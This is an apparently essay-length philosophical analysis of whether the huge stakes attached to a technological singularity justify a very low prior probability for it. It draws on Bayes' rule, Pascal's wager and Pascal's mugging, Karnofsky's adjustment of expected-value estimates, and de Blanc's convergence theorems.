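# Can the size of the stakes justify a low probability for the singularity?

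## The question and the ideas it rests on

A technological singularity is a hypothetical event: a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in machine intelligence far beyond the human level. People who take the idea seriously usually expect a great deal to hang on it. Such machines might end the human race, or they might help it to settle other star systems and fill them with vastly more people than have lived so far. Most attempts to say how probable this is draw on evidence about computers, brains and the pace of research. Some people give another kind of answer, which is that the singularity should get a very low probability because so much would depend on it. Their argument has three lines:

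1. The singularity would decide the fate of astronomically many lives.
2. Claims with stakes of that size deserve a very low probability before anyone looks at the evidence.
3. So the singularity deserves a very low probability.

The standard objection is that if the size of the stakes leads you to start from a low enough probability, nothing could ever convince you that a singularity was coming, even if it was.

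The argument depends on its second line, a principle that seems odd. A doctor does not think a tumour less likely to be malignant because the patient has five children. Whether the principle is more defensible than it seems depends on ideas from probability and decision theory, and on what "the singularity" means.

### The singularity and transformative AI

*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a paper on the history of the singularity, reports a count of nine overlapping conceptions of it. Three authors matter most here. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, uses the word for the point at which greater-than-human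 intelligence drives progress and "our models must be discarded". Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses it for an intelligence explosion by the mechanism Good described, whether or not speed or intelligence grows towards infinity.

Chalmers's version is the easiest to argue about because he sets it out in steps. He claims that there will be human-level AI within centuries, that within decades of that there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and that within further decades there will be AI at least as far above that human as the human is above a mouse. Each step assumes there are no "defeaters", his word for anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a disaster, a lack of inclination or deliberate prevention. Many people reject at least one of the steps, but none of them depends on how many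 lives are at stake.

Transformative AI is a less demanding idea. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. As the Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* points out, this definition is based on effects, whereas terms like "superintelligence" refer to capabilities. A very large number of AI systems, none of them smarter than a good human professional, might transform the world economy without an intelligence explosion.

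How much change would count as transformative is less clear. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says it is far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would amount to. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) sets a high bar, requiring machines that can perform every economically valuable task better than humans. Even so, it treats the singularity as a further step, the possible culmination of a later intelligence explosion. So a person can be confident of transformative AI and still doubt the singularity. The stakes also differ. A second industrial revolution would matter to billions of people, but the argument from stakes needs far larger numbers, which come from a picture of the distant future that is not part of the definition of transformative AI.

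### Credence, evidence and bits

A credence is the probability, from 0 to 1, that a person gives to a claim. Chalmers's credence in human-level AI before 2100, for instance, was over one half. A prior is the credence a person has before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the credence afterwards. The posterior from one piece of evidence becomes the prior for the next.

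Bayes' rule connects them. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false (a credence of 0.2 makes odds of 1 to 4). The rule is then

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 is one bit of evidence. Each further bit doubles the odds again, so n bits multiply them by 2^n: ten bits by about a thousand, twenty bits by about a million.

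Evidence that makes a claim a million times more probable is quite ordinary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, gives an example in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). If you flip a coin 20 times and write down the exact sequence of heads and tails, you are right to believe that sequence occurred, even though its probability before the first flip was 1 in 1,048,576.

Suppose you record the sequence wrongly one time in a hundred, and that every wrong sequence is equally likely. If the coin gave the sequence on your paper, the chance that you would write it down is 0.99. If the coin gave some other sequence, the chance that you would write down this one is 0.01 divided by 1,048,575, or roughly one in a hundred million. The likelihood ratio is about 104 million to 1, a little under 27 bits. Multiplying it by the prior odds of 1 to 1,048,575 gives posterior odds of 99 to 1 that the coin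 gave the sequence you wrote down.

Ordinary conversation can also provide strong evidence. Mark Xu observes that the prior odds of a stranger having his name are generously 1 to a million, but that people would probably bet on it at 20 to 1 once he has told them. Hearing him say his name therefore gives them about 24 bits of evidence.

So a low prior is not a major obstacle to belief. The objection to the argument from stakes works only if the argument requires a prior far below one in a million, and whether it does is a quantitative question.

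### Expected value and Pascal's wager

Standard decision theory tells you to choose the action with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. "Value" (or "utility") is a number for how much you care about an outcome and need not be money. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager*, you can pay a dollar to play a game with an even chance of returning three dollars or nothing. The expected return is ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5 dollars, or 0.5 dollars after subtracting the dollar you paid. *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, by the essayist Gwern, adds a practical reason to follow the rule, which is that the average result approaches the expected value over enough trials. That reason is much weaker for a bet that comes only once.

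Under this rule a large enough prize can make up for a small probability, and Blaise Pascal saw in the seventeenth century how far one could push that. He did not try to prove that God exists. He asked which way it pays to bet. If God exists, a person who wagers for him gains an infinite reward, and on the usual reading every other outcome is finite. Let p be your credence that God exists and f the finite value of having wagered for a God who does not exist. The expected value of wagering for God is then

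∞ × p + f × (1 − p) = ∞

for any p above zero (leaving aside infinitesimals), while the expected value of wagering against is finite. It makes no difference whether p is one half or one in a trillion.

The best-known reply is that Pascal left out the other gods. Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way. If several incompatible religions each offer an infinite reward, their expected values are all infinite and the rule gives no reason to prefer one. Other critics doubt that infinite utility makes sense at all. Both replies object to the infinite reward, which raises the question of what happens if the reward is finite but enormous.

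### Pascal's mugging

Yudkowsky raised that question in his 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if he is refused. Yudkowsky's 2013 essay retells the story with an offer to save people instead of a threat. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow is exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat it, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Three arrows give a tower of exponents, 3 to the 3 to the 3 and so on, with 7,625,597,484,987 layers. The stranger's number has four arrows, which makes it far larger still.

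You will think he is lying, but your credence in his story has to be low enough to offset the number of victims, and a standard formal account of how to set priors does not make it that low. That account applies a complexity penalty, halving a hypothesis's prior for each extra bit needed to describe it. The stranger's story takes many bits, since a full description would have to include the laws of the outer universe and his own place in it. But the number of victims adds very few, because a very short program can compute 3↑↑↑↑3. Adding more arrows barely lengthens the description, so the number of victims grows far faster than the prior shrinks. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the number of victims, then far outweighs anything else you might do with five dollars.

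The replies to Pascal are hard to apply here because the values are finite. Two infinite values can tie even when their probabilities differ, but with finite values, a tiny difference between the chance that paying saves those people and the chance that it kills them is enough to determine what the rule recommends. Yudkowsky said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than pay, and he left the problem open.

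Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun talks Pascal himself out of his wallet. The mugger first promises to come back the next day with double the money, then with ten times as much, but Pascal refuses. Raising the offer to 2,000 times the money only lowers Pascal's credence, since he doubts that the man has that much. The mugger then claims magical powers and offers extra days of happy life instead. Pascal gives a credence of one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16) that the mugger has the powers and will keep any promise he makes, "however extravagantly generous". The mugger then offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) happy days for a wallet worth one such day. The expected gain is 10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 days, less the one Pascal gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

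The dialogue is easier to follow than the post, but its numbers are incomparably smaller, and Yudkowsky thinks it therefore loses the problem he had in mind. A complexity penalty can offset stakes of 10^18. That number is about 2^60, so any hypothesis that takes more than 60 bits to describe has a prior below 1 in 10^18, and Yudkowsky says he would happily assign a lower probability than that to a random person's claim to run the world as a simulation. Even a googol lives (10^100) would require only 332 bits, and he thinks the full story would plausibly take more. The penalty fails when the payoff comes from exponentiating twice, as with a googolplex (10 to the power of a googol), because nobody can maintain that the story takes something like a googol bits to describe.

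This matters for the singularity because its stakes, on any count that takes known physics at face value, are on the scale of Bostrom's numbers, not Yudkowsky's. They can still dominate a calculation. One chance in 10^20 of saving 10^80 lives comes to 10^60 lives in expectation. But because the number of lives is definite, a low enough credence would make the expected value small, and one can argue about whether the credence should be as high as one in 10^20.

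Yudkowsky regrets coining the term "Pascal's mugging" because people came to apply it to any charitable appeal with high stakes, whatever its probability. A one-in-ten chance of a catastrophe is not a mugging, however many people the catastrophe would kill. Some cases fall in between. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger wants a pint of beer. He relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday act could affect it, rather than on magic.

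### How many lives?

The figure of 10^80 comes from *Pascal's Muggle*, where Yudkowsky uses it for the number of centuries of life the future might contain if an intelligence explosion goes well. It is a count of atoms, which he reuses without a serious derivation because, he says, the exact value is not his main concern. He notes that the number could be lower, because a century of life takes more than one computing operation, or higher, because matter can perform many operations over time and there is energy to extract from gravity. He also uses 10^80 both for the atoms within range of telescopes and for those in the galaxies people could one day reach, although the second number should be smaller because the expansion of the universe puts many visible galaxies out of reach.

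Bostrom's estimates are lower than Yudkowsky's and better supported. An EA Forum article cites his figure of 10^18 to 10^20 reachable stars, which could sustain about 10^35 biological humans or about 10^58 digital minds. The larger number is based on computing power. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of his book *Superintelligence*, gives at least 10^85 operations in total, or 10^27 for each emulated human life. A reader discussing that estimate notes that waiting for the universe to cool could yield another factor of 10^30, which would raise 10^58 to 10^88, above Yudkowsky's figure.

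The estimates of the number of future people run from 10^35 to beyond 10^80, and much of the gap depends on whether those people are biological or software. That range is too wide to be useful as a measurement, but it is less of a problem for an argument about priors, where the natural unit is the bit. 10^35 is about 2^116, 10^58 is about 2^193 and 10^80 is about 2^266, so an error by a factor of 10^45 is a difference of about 150 bits. Anyone who wants the size of the stakes to set the prior can use the highest of these figures without changing the nature of the problem.

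### Three claims under one word

The first line of the argument, that the singularity would decide the fate of astronomically many lives, runs together three separate claims:

- The singularity happens.
- A vast future follows, with something like 10^35 to 10^80 lives in it.
- People alive now can affect how that future goes, or whether it comes about.

None of these claims follows from the one before. Machines could go through an intelligence explosion and then destroy themselves and everyone else, or stay on one planet. Humans might spread slowly through the galaxy over millions of years without a singularity. Good's mechanism and Chalmers's steps bear only on the first claim. Vinge's definition, if anything, makes the second harder to support, because the population of the far future is hard to estimate once our models of the world have stopped working.

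The third claim can fail while the first two hold. Vinge argued that if the singularity can happen then it will, because competition would defeat any attempt to ban it. He still thought people had some influence, and compared them to someone who starts an avalanche and has some freedom over the initial conditions, though the right nudge may not be clear. A stricter fatalist would deny even that influence. A singularity and a vast future might then both be certain, but no decision made today would affect any of the lives in that future.

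The probability that all three claims are true is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given both. A very low product doesn't show which factor is low. Someone could give the singularity a credence of one half, think a vast future quite likely to follow, and still give all three claims together a probability of one in 10^60, because they find it incredible that they, of all the people who will ever live, would influence that future. That position may be wrong, but it is consistent. An argument from the size of the stakes to the conclusion that no singularity is coming therefore has to show that the first claim is the improbable one. The best-known penalty on large stakes, the leverage penalty, is based on the third claim. It lowers a hypothesis's prior in proportion to the number of people you could affect if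 the hypothesis were true.

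## What the size of a claimed payoff says about its probability

The simplest argument from stakes needs no theory of priors. Someone describes a future in which everything depends on the next few decades, and the listener answers that this sounds like Pascal's wager, so it is almost certainly false. Yudkowsky (2009) objects to that answer in *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*. His main example is cryonics, which means freezing people at death in the hope that later technology can revive them. One person says that if it works, the payoff could be a thousand extra years of life, and another asks whether that isn't a form of Pascal's wager.

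Yudkowsky thinks people misremember what is wrong with Pascal's wager. He says it fails because the Christian God is a complicated hypothesis with a tiny probability, and because other gods, just as improbable, would punish the same act. The size of the prize causes neither problem, so you have to check for each of them separately. He thinks cryonics has neither. If the brain stores memories in the way neuroscientists now believe, and technology keeps advancing, you would expect revival, and the bad outcomes (such as waking up in a dystopia that won't let you die) are too exotic to balance the good ones. Disagreeing with him about cryonics means disagreeing about neuroscience and the future of technology.

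He parodies the reasoning in four steps: cryonics has a large payoff, so the case for it would hold even if the probability were tiny, so the probability is tiny, so there is no point in thinking about it. Advocates often supply the second step themselves to make their case sound stronger, but the third does not follow from it, because the actual probability may be much higher than the minimum the case needs.

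One reader in *[SEQ RERUN] The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, a later discussion of the post, thought Yudkowsky had the wager wrong. The reader argued that rival gods do not cancel exactly, because a religion's existence is at least a few bits of evidence for it, so the size of the payoff is the problem. The reader is right about decisions, but a large payoff dominates an expected-value calculation, as in Pascal's mugging, only when the probability has not fallen in proportion.

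For an ideal reasoner, how much an outcome matters is not evidence about whether it will occur. Evidence for a claim is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false, but how much you care about an asteroid impact is the same whether or not the asteroid is going to hit. Two astronomers could have identical observations of the asteroid even if only one of them cares whether humanity survives. If higher stakes lowered credence, that astronomer would have to think an impact less likely than the other does, although they agree about the orbit.

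A rule that lowered the credence of every high-stakes claim would also be inconsistent. An impact and a miss have the same stakes, because the stakes are the difference in value between them. The rule would therefore have to lower both credences, which is impossible because they must add up to 1.

A more careful rule, such as the leverage penalty, could avoid these problems by penalising a claim for the facts it asserts instead of the value at stake. How many people exist and how many of them you can affect are factual questions, and some answers may be less probable than others. Some people would also set low priors to keep expected values finite, but wanting them finite does not make a claim any less likely to be true.

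### When a large number is a warning

Most people hear about enormous stakes from somebody else, and the fact that somebody made the claim is itself evidence about whether it is true. Suppose a stranger asks to borrow ten dollars, and you think he is as likely to be honest as not. One honest borrower in a thousand would promise to repay the money a thousandfold, and one swindler in ten would. That promise is 100 times as likely to come from a swindler as from an honest borrower, so hearing it lowers your credence that he is honest from 1/2 to 1/101. If honest people and swindlers promise to double the money equally often, that promise leaves your credence at 1/2. Bostrom's Pascal reasons this way when he trusts the mugger less after the mugger raises his offer.

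But the probability need not fall as fast as the claimed payoff rises. In this example, the thousandfold promise still has an expected return of about 99 dollars (10,000 divided by 101), compared with 10 dollars for the promise to double the money.

People who talk about AI have some of the swindler's incentives, even if they are sincere. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical overview of speculation about AI, Grba (2025) notes that AI researchers have made bold predictions since the field's early days. He attributes this to vague core assumptions, the worldviews of the people involved and the temptation to exploit the economic and political turmoil around AI. If he is right, a confident announcement that the singularity will decide everything is weak evidence that it will.

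Weak evidence for a claim is not evidence against it. If someone would announce a singularity whether or not one was coming, the likelihood ratio of the announcement is 1, and your credence should not change. It should fall only if such people are more likely to make the announcement when no singularity is coming. The truth of the stranger's promise depends on his honesty, but whether machines can design better machines does not depend on the honesty of the people who raise money on the prospect.

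A poor track record can justify a larger reduction in probability. Most people who have claimed that their own cause would decide the fate of the world were wrong, and their record is a reasonable base rate. The more failures there are, the lower the probability it supports. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a run of failures, gives the next case a 1 in (n + 2) chance of success after n failures and no successes. A thousand failed prophecies therefore justify a prior of about 1 in 1,000. Raising that prior to even odds takes about ten bits of evidence, less than half of what you get when a stranger tells you his name.

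If each of the roughly 100 billion people ever born had made such a claim and been wrong, the next claim would get a prior of about 1 in 100 billion, or 37 bits. A prior of one in the number of lives at stake would be about 116 bits, even using the lowest estimate of 10^35 future lives. So a bad record can justify a lot of scepticism, but no record that humans could have compiled would justify a prior that low.

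Large outcomes can also be less probable because they require more conditions to hold. A future with 10^58 digital minds requires computers that can run minds, a civilisation that lasts long enough to leave its own planet, and probes that can reach distant galaxies. Each condition multiplies the probability by something less than 1, so this is a good reason for a lower credence. But the size of the reduction depends on the number of conditions, which grows much more slowly than the number of lives. A civilisation that can settle one distant galaxy has already met most of the conditions for settling a thousand. Ten independent conditions with an even chance each give a probability of 1 in 1,024. Reaching 1 in 10^35 would take about 116 of them, and I know of no account of the future with that many independent parts.

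Some very large outcomes need few conditions. Yudkowsky's other example from 2009 is an infinite future. Known physics seems to rule one out, because a finite amount of matter can do only a finite amount of computation and the universe is expanding too fast for anyone to collect infinite matter. But many simple systems of laws would permit endless computation, including Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid change according to a few short rules. A single discovery as big as quantum mechanics might therefore make an infinite future look possible again, and Yudkowsky does not think this possibility should get a prior as tiny as the one he gives to one particular god.

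This kind of reasoning bears mostly on the claim that a vast future follows a singularity, since an intelligence explosion needs no intergalactic probes.

### Pascal's scams

The computer scientist Nick Szabo combined several of these suspicions in a July 2012 blog post. He defined a "Pascal's scam" as a movement or belief system that asks people to hope for, or worry about, very improbable outcomes with very large consequences. Naive expected-value reasoning makes such outcomes look worth the effort. By that reasoning, one chance in 1,000 of winning a billion dollars justifies up to nearly a million dollars' worth of effort.

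Szabo objected that in real life a low probability usually reflects poor evidence, unlike the known odds of a lottery. When the evidence is poor, nobody can tell a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a billion, and a little more evidence could change the estimate drastically. The consequences are just as uncertain, so an attempt to reach utopia may lead to dystopia. Believers usually cannot propose an affordable experiment that would greatly lower their estimate, so the evidence stays poor. He advised people to spend their time learning about what has actually happened.

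He treated the "robot apocalypse" as one scam among many and compared it with the space colonies that young engineers dreamed of in the 1970s and the self-replicating nanotechnology that Eric Drexler predicted in the 1980s. According to *[LINK] Nick Szabo*, a LessWrong thread about the post, he confirmed that he meant people who expect a singularity, including his colleague Robin Hanson.

Szabo's point about poor evidence weakens expected-value reasoning less than he suggests. If you think 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a billion are equally likely to be right, your credence should be their average, which is about 1 in 2,000, or half the higher figure. Szabo also says that new evidence is as likely to cut the probability by some factor as to raise it by the same factor. But your credence now should equal the average of the credences you expect to have later. If it is 1 in 1,000, and you think new evidence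 is equally likely to move it to 1 in 100 or to 1 in 10,000, that average is about 1 in 200, so your present credence is too low.

Szabo adds that a decrease is more likely because of human bias. If the credence could rise or fall tenfold, 1 in 1,000 is coherent as long as you expect ten decreases for every increase. But then 1 in 1,000 is already the right credence, so its fragility is no reason to lower it further.

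The lack of experiments is a better complaint, and it doesn't apply to asteroids. Szabo said in the thread that the asteroid threat is probably not a scam. Astronomers can compute the odds from orbits, engineers can simulate and test ways to deal with an asteroid, and more observations improve the estimate. Another participant noted that a search costing roughly 100 million dollars had located more than 90 per cent of the asteroids big enough to cause a mass extinction. In Szabo's view, general AI fails the same tests because there are nearly endless ways to imagine it going wrong and no observations to choose between them. An asteroid and a hostile AI could both end the human race, so his tests separate a scam from a sensible worry by the quality of the evidence rather than the size of the stakes.

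The participant who brought up the asteroid search also argued that if preventing extinction by AI is valuable because of all the future generations, then preventing extinction by an asteroid or an engineered disease is about as valuable for the same reason. The astronomical number appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. Work on AI is then the better choice only if it reduces the probability of extinction more for a given cost.

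Szabo doubted that general AI would have extreme consequences mainly because he thought specialised algorithms are generally far better than general ones. Any general AI would therefore be much worse at each particular task than the specialised software of its day, and the effects of automation would keep arriving one task at a time, as they had for decades. This argument does not depend on the size of the stakes. Other participants replied that a general AI could invent or choose specialised algorithms when it needed them, and asked why evolution had produced humans if specialists always win. Szabo answered that choosing algorithms is a specialty too. He claimed only to be far more confident in his view than in the opposing case, not to be highly confident in it. His argument, made in 2012, looks weaker now that general-purpose language models do translation and many other jobs that once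 needed dedicated software.

Several people in *[LINK] Nick Szabo* said that Szabo had misdescribed his targets. The Singularity Institute, the research group that Yudkowsky co-founded, maintained that a catastrophe from AI was quite probable and rejected appeals to tiny probabilities. Someone else pointed out that a listener who finds the Institute's case unconvincing may still assign a tiny probability to an enormous payoff.

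The thread then turned to whether anyone should give the Institute money. One critic argued that a donation matters only if the Institute succeeds where everybody else would have failed, which adds several more conditions. The critic also wanted to judge the Institute by the record of "prophetic groups" in general. A defender asked whether that class included the people who campaigned about nuclear weapons in the 1930s. I don't think there is a neutral way to choose the class, but the choice has a limited effect because any track record can supply only a few bits of evidence. Most of this dispute was about a particular organisation, which could have been useless even if a singularity was certain.

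### Karnofsky's adjustment

Szabo offered no formula for how far to discount a large claim. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had proposed one the year before in GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He was arguing against donors who rank charities by rough estimates of the good done per dollar. Some of them had told him that charities working against human extinction must be the best, because "any imaginable probability of success" would give those charities the highest expected value. He objected that such rankings ignore how reliable each estimate is.

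He gives the example of two restaurants, one with three reviews averaging 5 stars and another with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second rating more. BeerAdvocate handles the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66. Under that rule, the first restaurant gets (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13 = 3.97 and the second gets 4.70. The imaginary reviews act as a prior, which counts for more when there are fewer real reviews.

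His general model does the same for the value of an action. Before you see any estimate, your prior for the action's value is a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The unit is therefore the typical spread in value among the actions you might take. Somebody then gives you an estimate x, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation s. Bayes' rule averages the prior mean and the estimate, weighting each by one over its variance:

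posterior mean = (0 × 1 + x × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = x / (1 + s²)

For Pascal's mugging, Karnofsky assumes that an estimate of x is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2x, so he sets the error s equal to x. The posterior mean is then x / (1 + x²), which is greatest at x = 1, so beyond that point a larger claim makes the action worth less. Someone who allows a 99.99 per cent chance that a claim of one million is nonsense, and therefore multiplies it by 0.0001, gets a value of 100, whereas Karnofsky's formula gives about one millionth.

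That result depends heavily on the assumption about error. The table shows the posterior mean under his assumption and under two alternatives.

| Estimate x | Error always 1 | Error = √x | Error = x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

With a fixed error, the prior halves every estimate, and the largest claim still has the highest value by a wide margin. When the error grows as the square root of the claim, the posterior mean levels off just below 1. Larger claims end up with smaller values only if the error grows faster than that. For a mugger who makes up numbers, an error as large as the claim seems, if anything, too small. For other large estimates, an error of that size has to be justified case by case. Some readers also objected that a prior centred on ordinary values already discounts large claims, so assuming a larger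 error discounts them twice for the same reason. I think that is right unless there is independent reason to believe that the larger estimate is less precise.

The model also depends on the thin tails of the normal distribution, which gives almost no probability to values far from the mean. The prior chance of a value above 10 is about 1 in 10^23. For a value above 1,000, it is one in a number with more than 217,000 digits, which implies a degree of certainty that few people have about anything.

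If we keep Karnofsky's assumption about error but replace the normal prior with a Cauchy distribution, a similar-looking curve with much heavier tails, the posterior mean for large claims settles at about 0.95 instead of falling towards zero. With even heavier tails, it rises with the claim. These distributions are extreme, and with a moderately heavy tail the mean would still fall. A more ordinary alternative is to measure value on a logarithmic scale. Karnofsky says his analysis extends to that case, and data on health programmes suggest that this scale fits them better. If one standard deviation is a factor of ten for both the prior and the error, a claim that something is a million times as good as the typical action shrinks to a median of a thousand times. A claim of a trillion shrinks to a million, so the larger claim still has the higher estimate despite the severe discount.

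The part of Karnofsky's case that needs the fewest assumptions is the optimizer's curse, a statistical effect that James Smith and Robert Winkler named in 2006. Suppose you estimate the value of many options, with errors that are as likely to be too high as too low, and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if you were honest and careful, that estimate will on average be too high, because overestimated options are more likely to come out on top. If ten projects are all worth exactly 0 and each estimate has an error of standard deviation 1, the best-looking project will appear to be worth about 1.5 on average. With a hundred projects, the figure is about 2.5.

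Anyone who compares every cause they can think of and picks the one with the greatest calculated stakes should expect this kind of disappointment. Karnofsky's formula corrects for it by moving each estimate towards the prior, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. The cause that looks best will still usually be among the best if the causes differ a lot in value and the errors are small.

Karnofsky said that he trusted his intuitions about such cases more than his formal framework, and that he would probably still hold his view if the framework turned out to be flawed.

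### An action's value and an event's probability

Critics on LessWrong argued that priors like Karnofsky's imply absurdly low probabilities. If a normal prior makes it practically impossible for any charity to be extremely cost-effective, then it is practically impossible for anyone to avert a catastrophe cheaply, and we could conclude without any evidence that humanity is heading for disaster or stagnation. The prior also implies that some past charitable projects were practically impossible. A logarithmic prior reduces these problems but still heavily penalizes past successes.

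Karnofsky replied that he had never thought priors could rule out a high value, and he agreed that Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity. He thought it does defeat the case for a charity that has no strong argument that it can make a difference and relies on the observation that even a tiny chance of success would be worth a great deal. He wanted a strong overall case for the charity's likely impact, and he thought one could be made.

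He also said that his prior was over how good an action is compared with the alternatives, so it did not imply a very low probability for any particular event. Suppose action A seems to have one chance in 10^10 of saving 10^30 lives, while action B has an even chance of saving one. In expected lives saved, A seems better by a factor of more than 10^20. That estimate could be wrong because A's chance of success is lower than it seems. But B could also be better than it seems, since the person you save may go on to help others, with some small chance of an enormous effect in the long run. Or the calculation may have left out other consequences of either action. The adjustment gives you a reason to doubt A's lead, but it doesn't show which of these mistakes you made.

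Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said people who work on existential risk should not argue from low probabilities of large impacts, because some ways of reducing the risk have at least a moderate chance of working and are a better use of the same money.

So Karnofsky's formula cannot justify the low prior that the argument from stakes needs. The formula adjusts estimates of what a donation or a career would achieve, which depends on whether people alive now can affect the future. The probability of a singularity has to be estimated from other evidence. A donor could accept the adjustment in full, put the chance of a singularity at 90 per cent, and still give to a deworming programme.

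## Priors chosen to keep expected value finite

Karnofsky discounted large estimates because they are often wrong. Other people discount large payoffs to keep expected value finite. Under a standard way of setting priors, the expected value of an action may not exist, and making huge payoffs improbable enough would ensure that it does.

### A sum that never settles

A mugger names one vast payoff, but you can think of others yourself. Any hypothesis on which your next action saves a vast number of lives has some prior probability, and the expected value of the action is a sum over all such hypotheses. Yudkowsky explains in *Pascal's Muggle* that he meant the mugging to expose the problem that this sum need not converge to a finite number as you add more terms.

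As a simplified example, suppose there is one hypothesis for each whole number n, and it takes n bits to describe. The complexity penalty gives it a prior of 2^-n, and if it is true, your action saves 2^(2^n) lives. To get the expected number of lives saved, we multiply each prior by the lives at stake and add the results. The first four terms are 2, 4, 32 and 4,096, and the fifth is about 134 million. The total grows without limit, even though each hypothesis is half as probable as the one before.

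The same penalty works well for predictions because probabilities, unlike payoffs, have an upper limit. No hypothesis can give an observation a probability above 1, so a hypothesis with a prior of one in a million can shift a prediction by at most about one part in a million.

If paying the mugger and refusing him both have infinite expected value, maximizing expected value gives no reason to prefer either, as with Pascal's rival gods. If you also include hypotheses on which the same action kills vast numbers of people, the running total can swing between enormous gains and enormous losses, depending on the order in which you add the terms. Drinking a second cup of tea raises the same difficulty, since some improbable hypothesis ties an enormous gain to it.

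The general result comes from de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. He treats the environment as an unknown function that takes a whole number (your action) and returns another (what happens). A function is computable if some program can work out its value for every input. His theorem has three conditions:

1. Your hypotheses include every computable function that fits the finite set of observations you have made so far.
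2. Each of these has a positive prior, and the priors never fall below some positive computable function of a program's place in a numbered list of all programs.
3. Your utility function is unbounded, and its absolute value is always at least that of some unbounded computable function.

The expected utility of any action you have not yet tried then fails to converge.

The proof uses a function B that exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For an untried action k, B(x) is the largest number that any of the programs numbered up to x returns on k, ignoring programs that never halt. For each program that raises this maximum, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that reproduces all your past observations and then, on action k, returns an outcome whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as the new maximum. The second condition limits how fast the priors of these hypotheses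 can shrink. B grows enough to exceed that limit infinitely often, so infinitely many terms in the expected utility sum have a size of at least 1, and the sum cannot converge. More data would not help, because these hypotheses fit whatever you have observed.

So a computable utility function gives convergent expected utilities only if it is bounded. The later paper *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends this result to an agent that acts repeatedly and cares about the whole sequence of its perceptions. De Blanc mentions several ways to avoid divergence, including a smaller set of hypotheses and an uncomputable utility function, and suggests that bounded utility may be the simplest.

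### Lowering the priors to match

Another option is to keep utility unbounded and choose a prior that falls at least as fast as the payoff rises. In the example, you can do this by dividing each prior by the payoff.

| n | Payoff | Old prior | Old term | New prior | New term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 16 | 1/4 | 4 | 1/64 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 256 | 1/8 | 32 | 1/2,048 | 1/8 |
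| 4 | 65,536 | 1/16 | 4,096 | 1/1,048,576 | 1/16 |

The new terms add up to 1. The new priors add up to only about 0.14, which leaves 0.86 for hypotheses on which your action has no such payoff.

The prior still needs the complexity penalty, because a prior of one divided by the payoff alone would make every term equal 1, and the sum would diverge again. The same thing happens in the St Petersburg gamble, a much older puzzle that offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8 and so on forever.

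If the repair is applied to all computable hypotheses, it has to break de Blanc's second condition, which requires a computable minimum for the prior. A complexity penalty meets that condition because the length of a hypothesis's description sets a minimum prior. The repaired prior can't have a computable minimum of this kind, because expected value would diverge again. You have to know how large a payoff a hypothesis predicts before you can assign it a probability.

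The repair also requires much less than the argument from stakes needs. Whether a sum converges depends only on its tail, so you can leave any finite number of terms unchanged. If you keep the old priors for the first nine hypotheses in the example and divide by the payoff only from the tenth onwards, the expected value is finite (though it has 152 digits), and every payoff up to about 10^154 lives keeps its ordinary prior. The highest estimate of future lives mentioned so far was about 10^88. So wanting a finite sum is no reason to lower the prior of any future that fits known physics.

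### The case for dogmatism

Philosophers call this repair the dogmatic response, and they rarely mean it as praise. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends it. "Recklessness" here means accepting a gamble with an arbitrarily small chance of success if the prize is large enough. The author's argument goes roughly as follows:

1. We should maximise expected utility.
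2. Utility has no upper bound, at least in ethics, because doing the same thing for twice as many people is twice as good.
3. If some available actions have infinite expected utility, making decisions this way becomes practically impossible.
4. Only priors that penalise large utilities can rule such actions out, so we should adopt them.
5. If those priors suit the world, we will decide well, and if they don't, we were doomed anyway.

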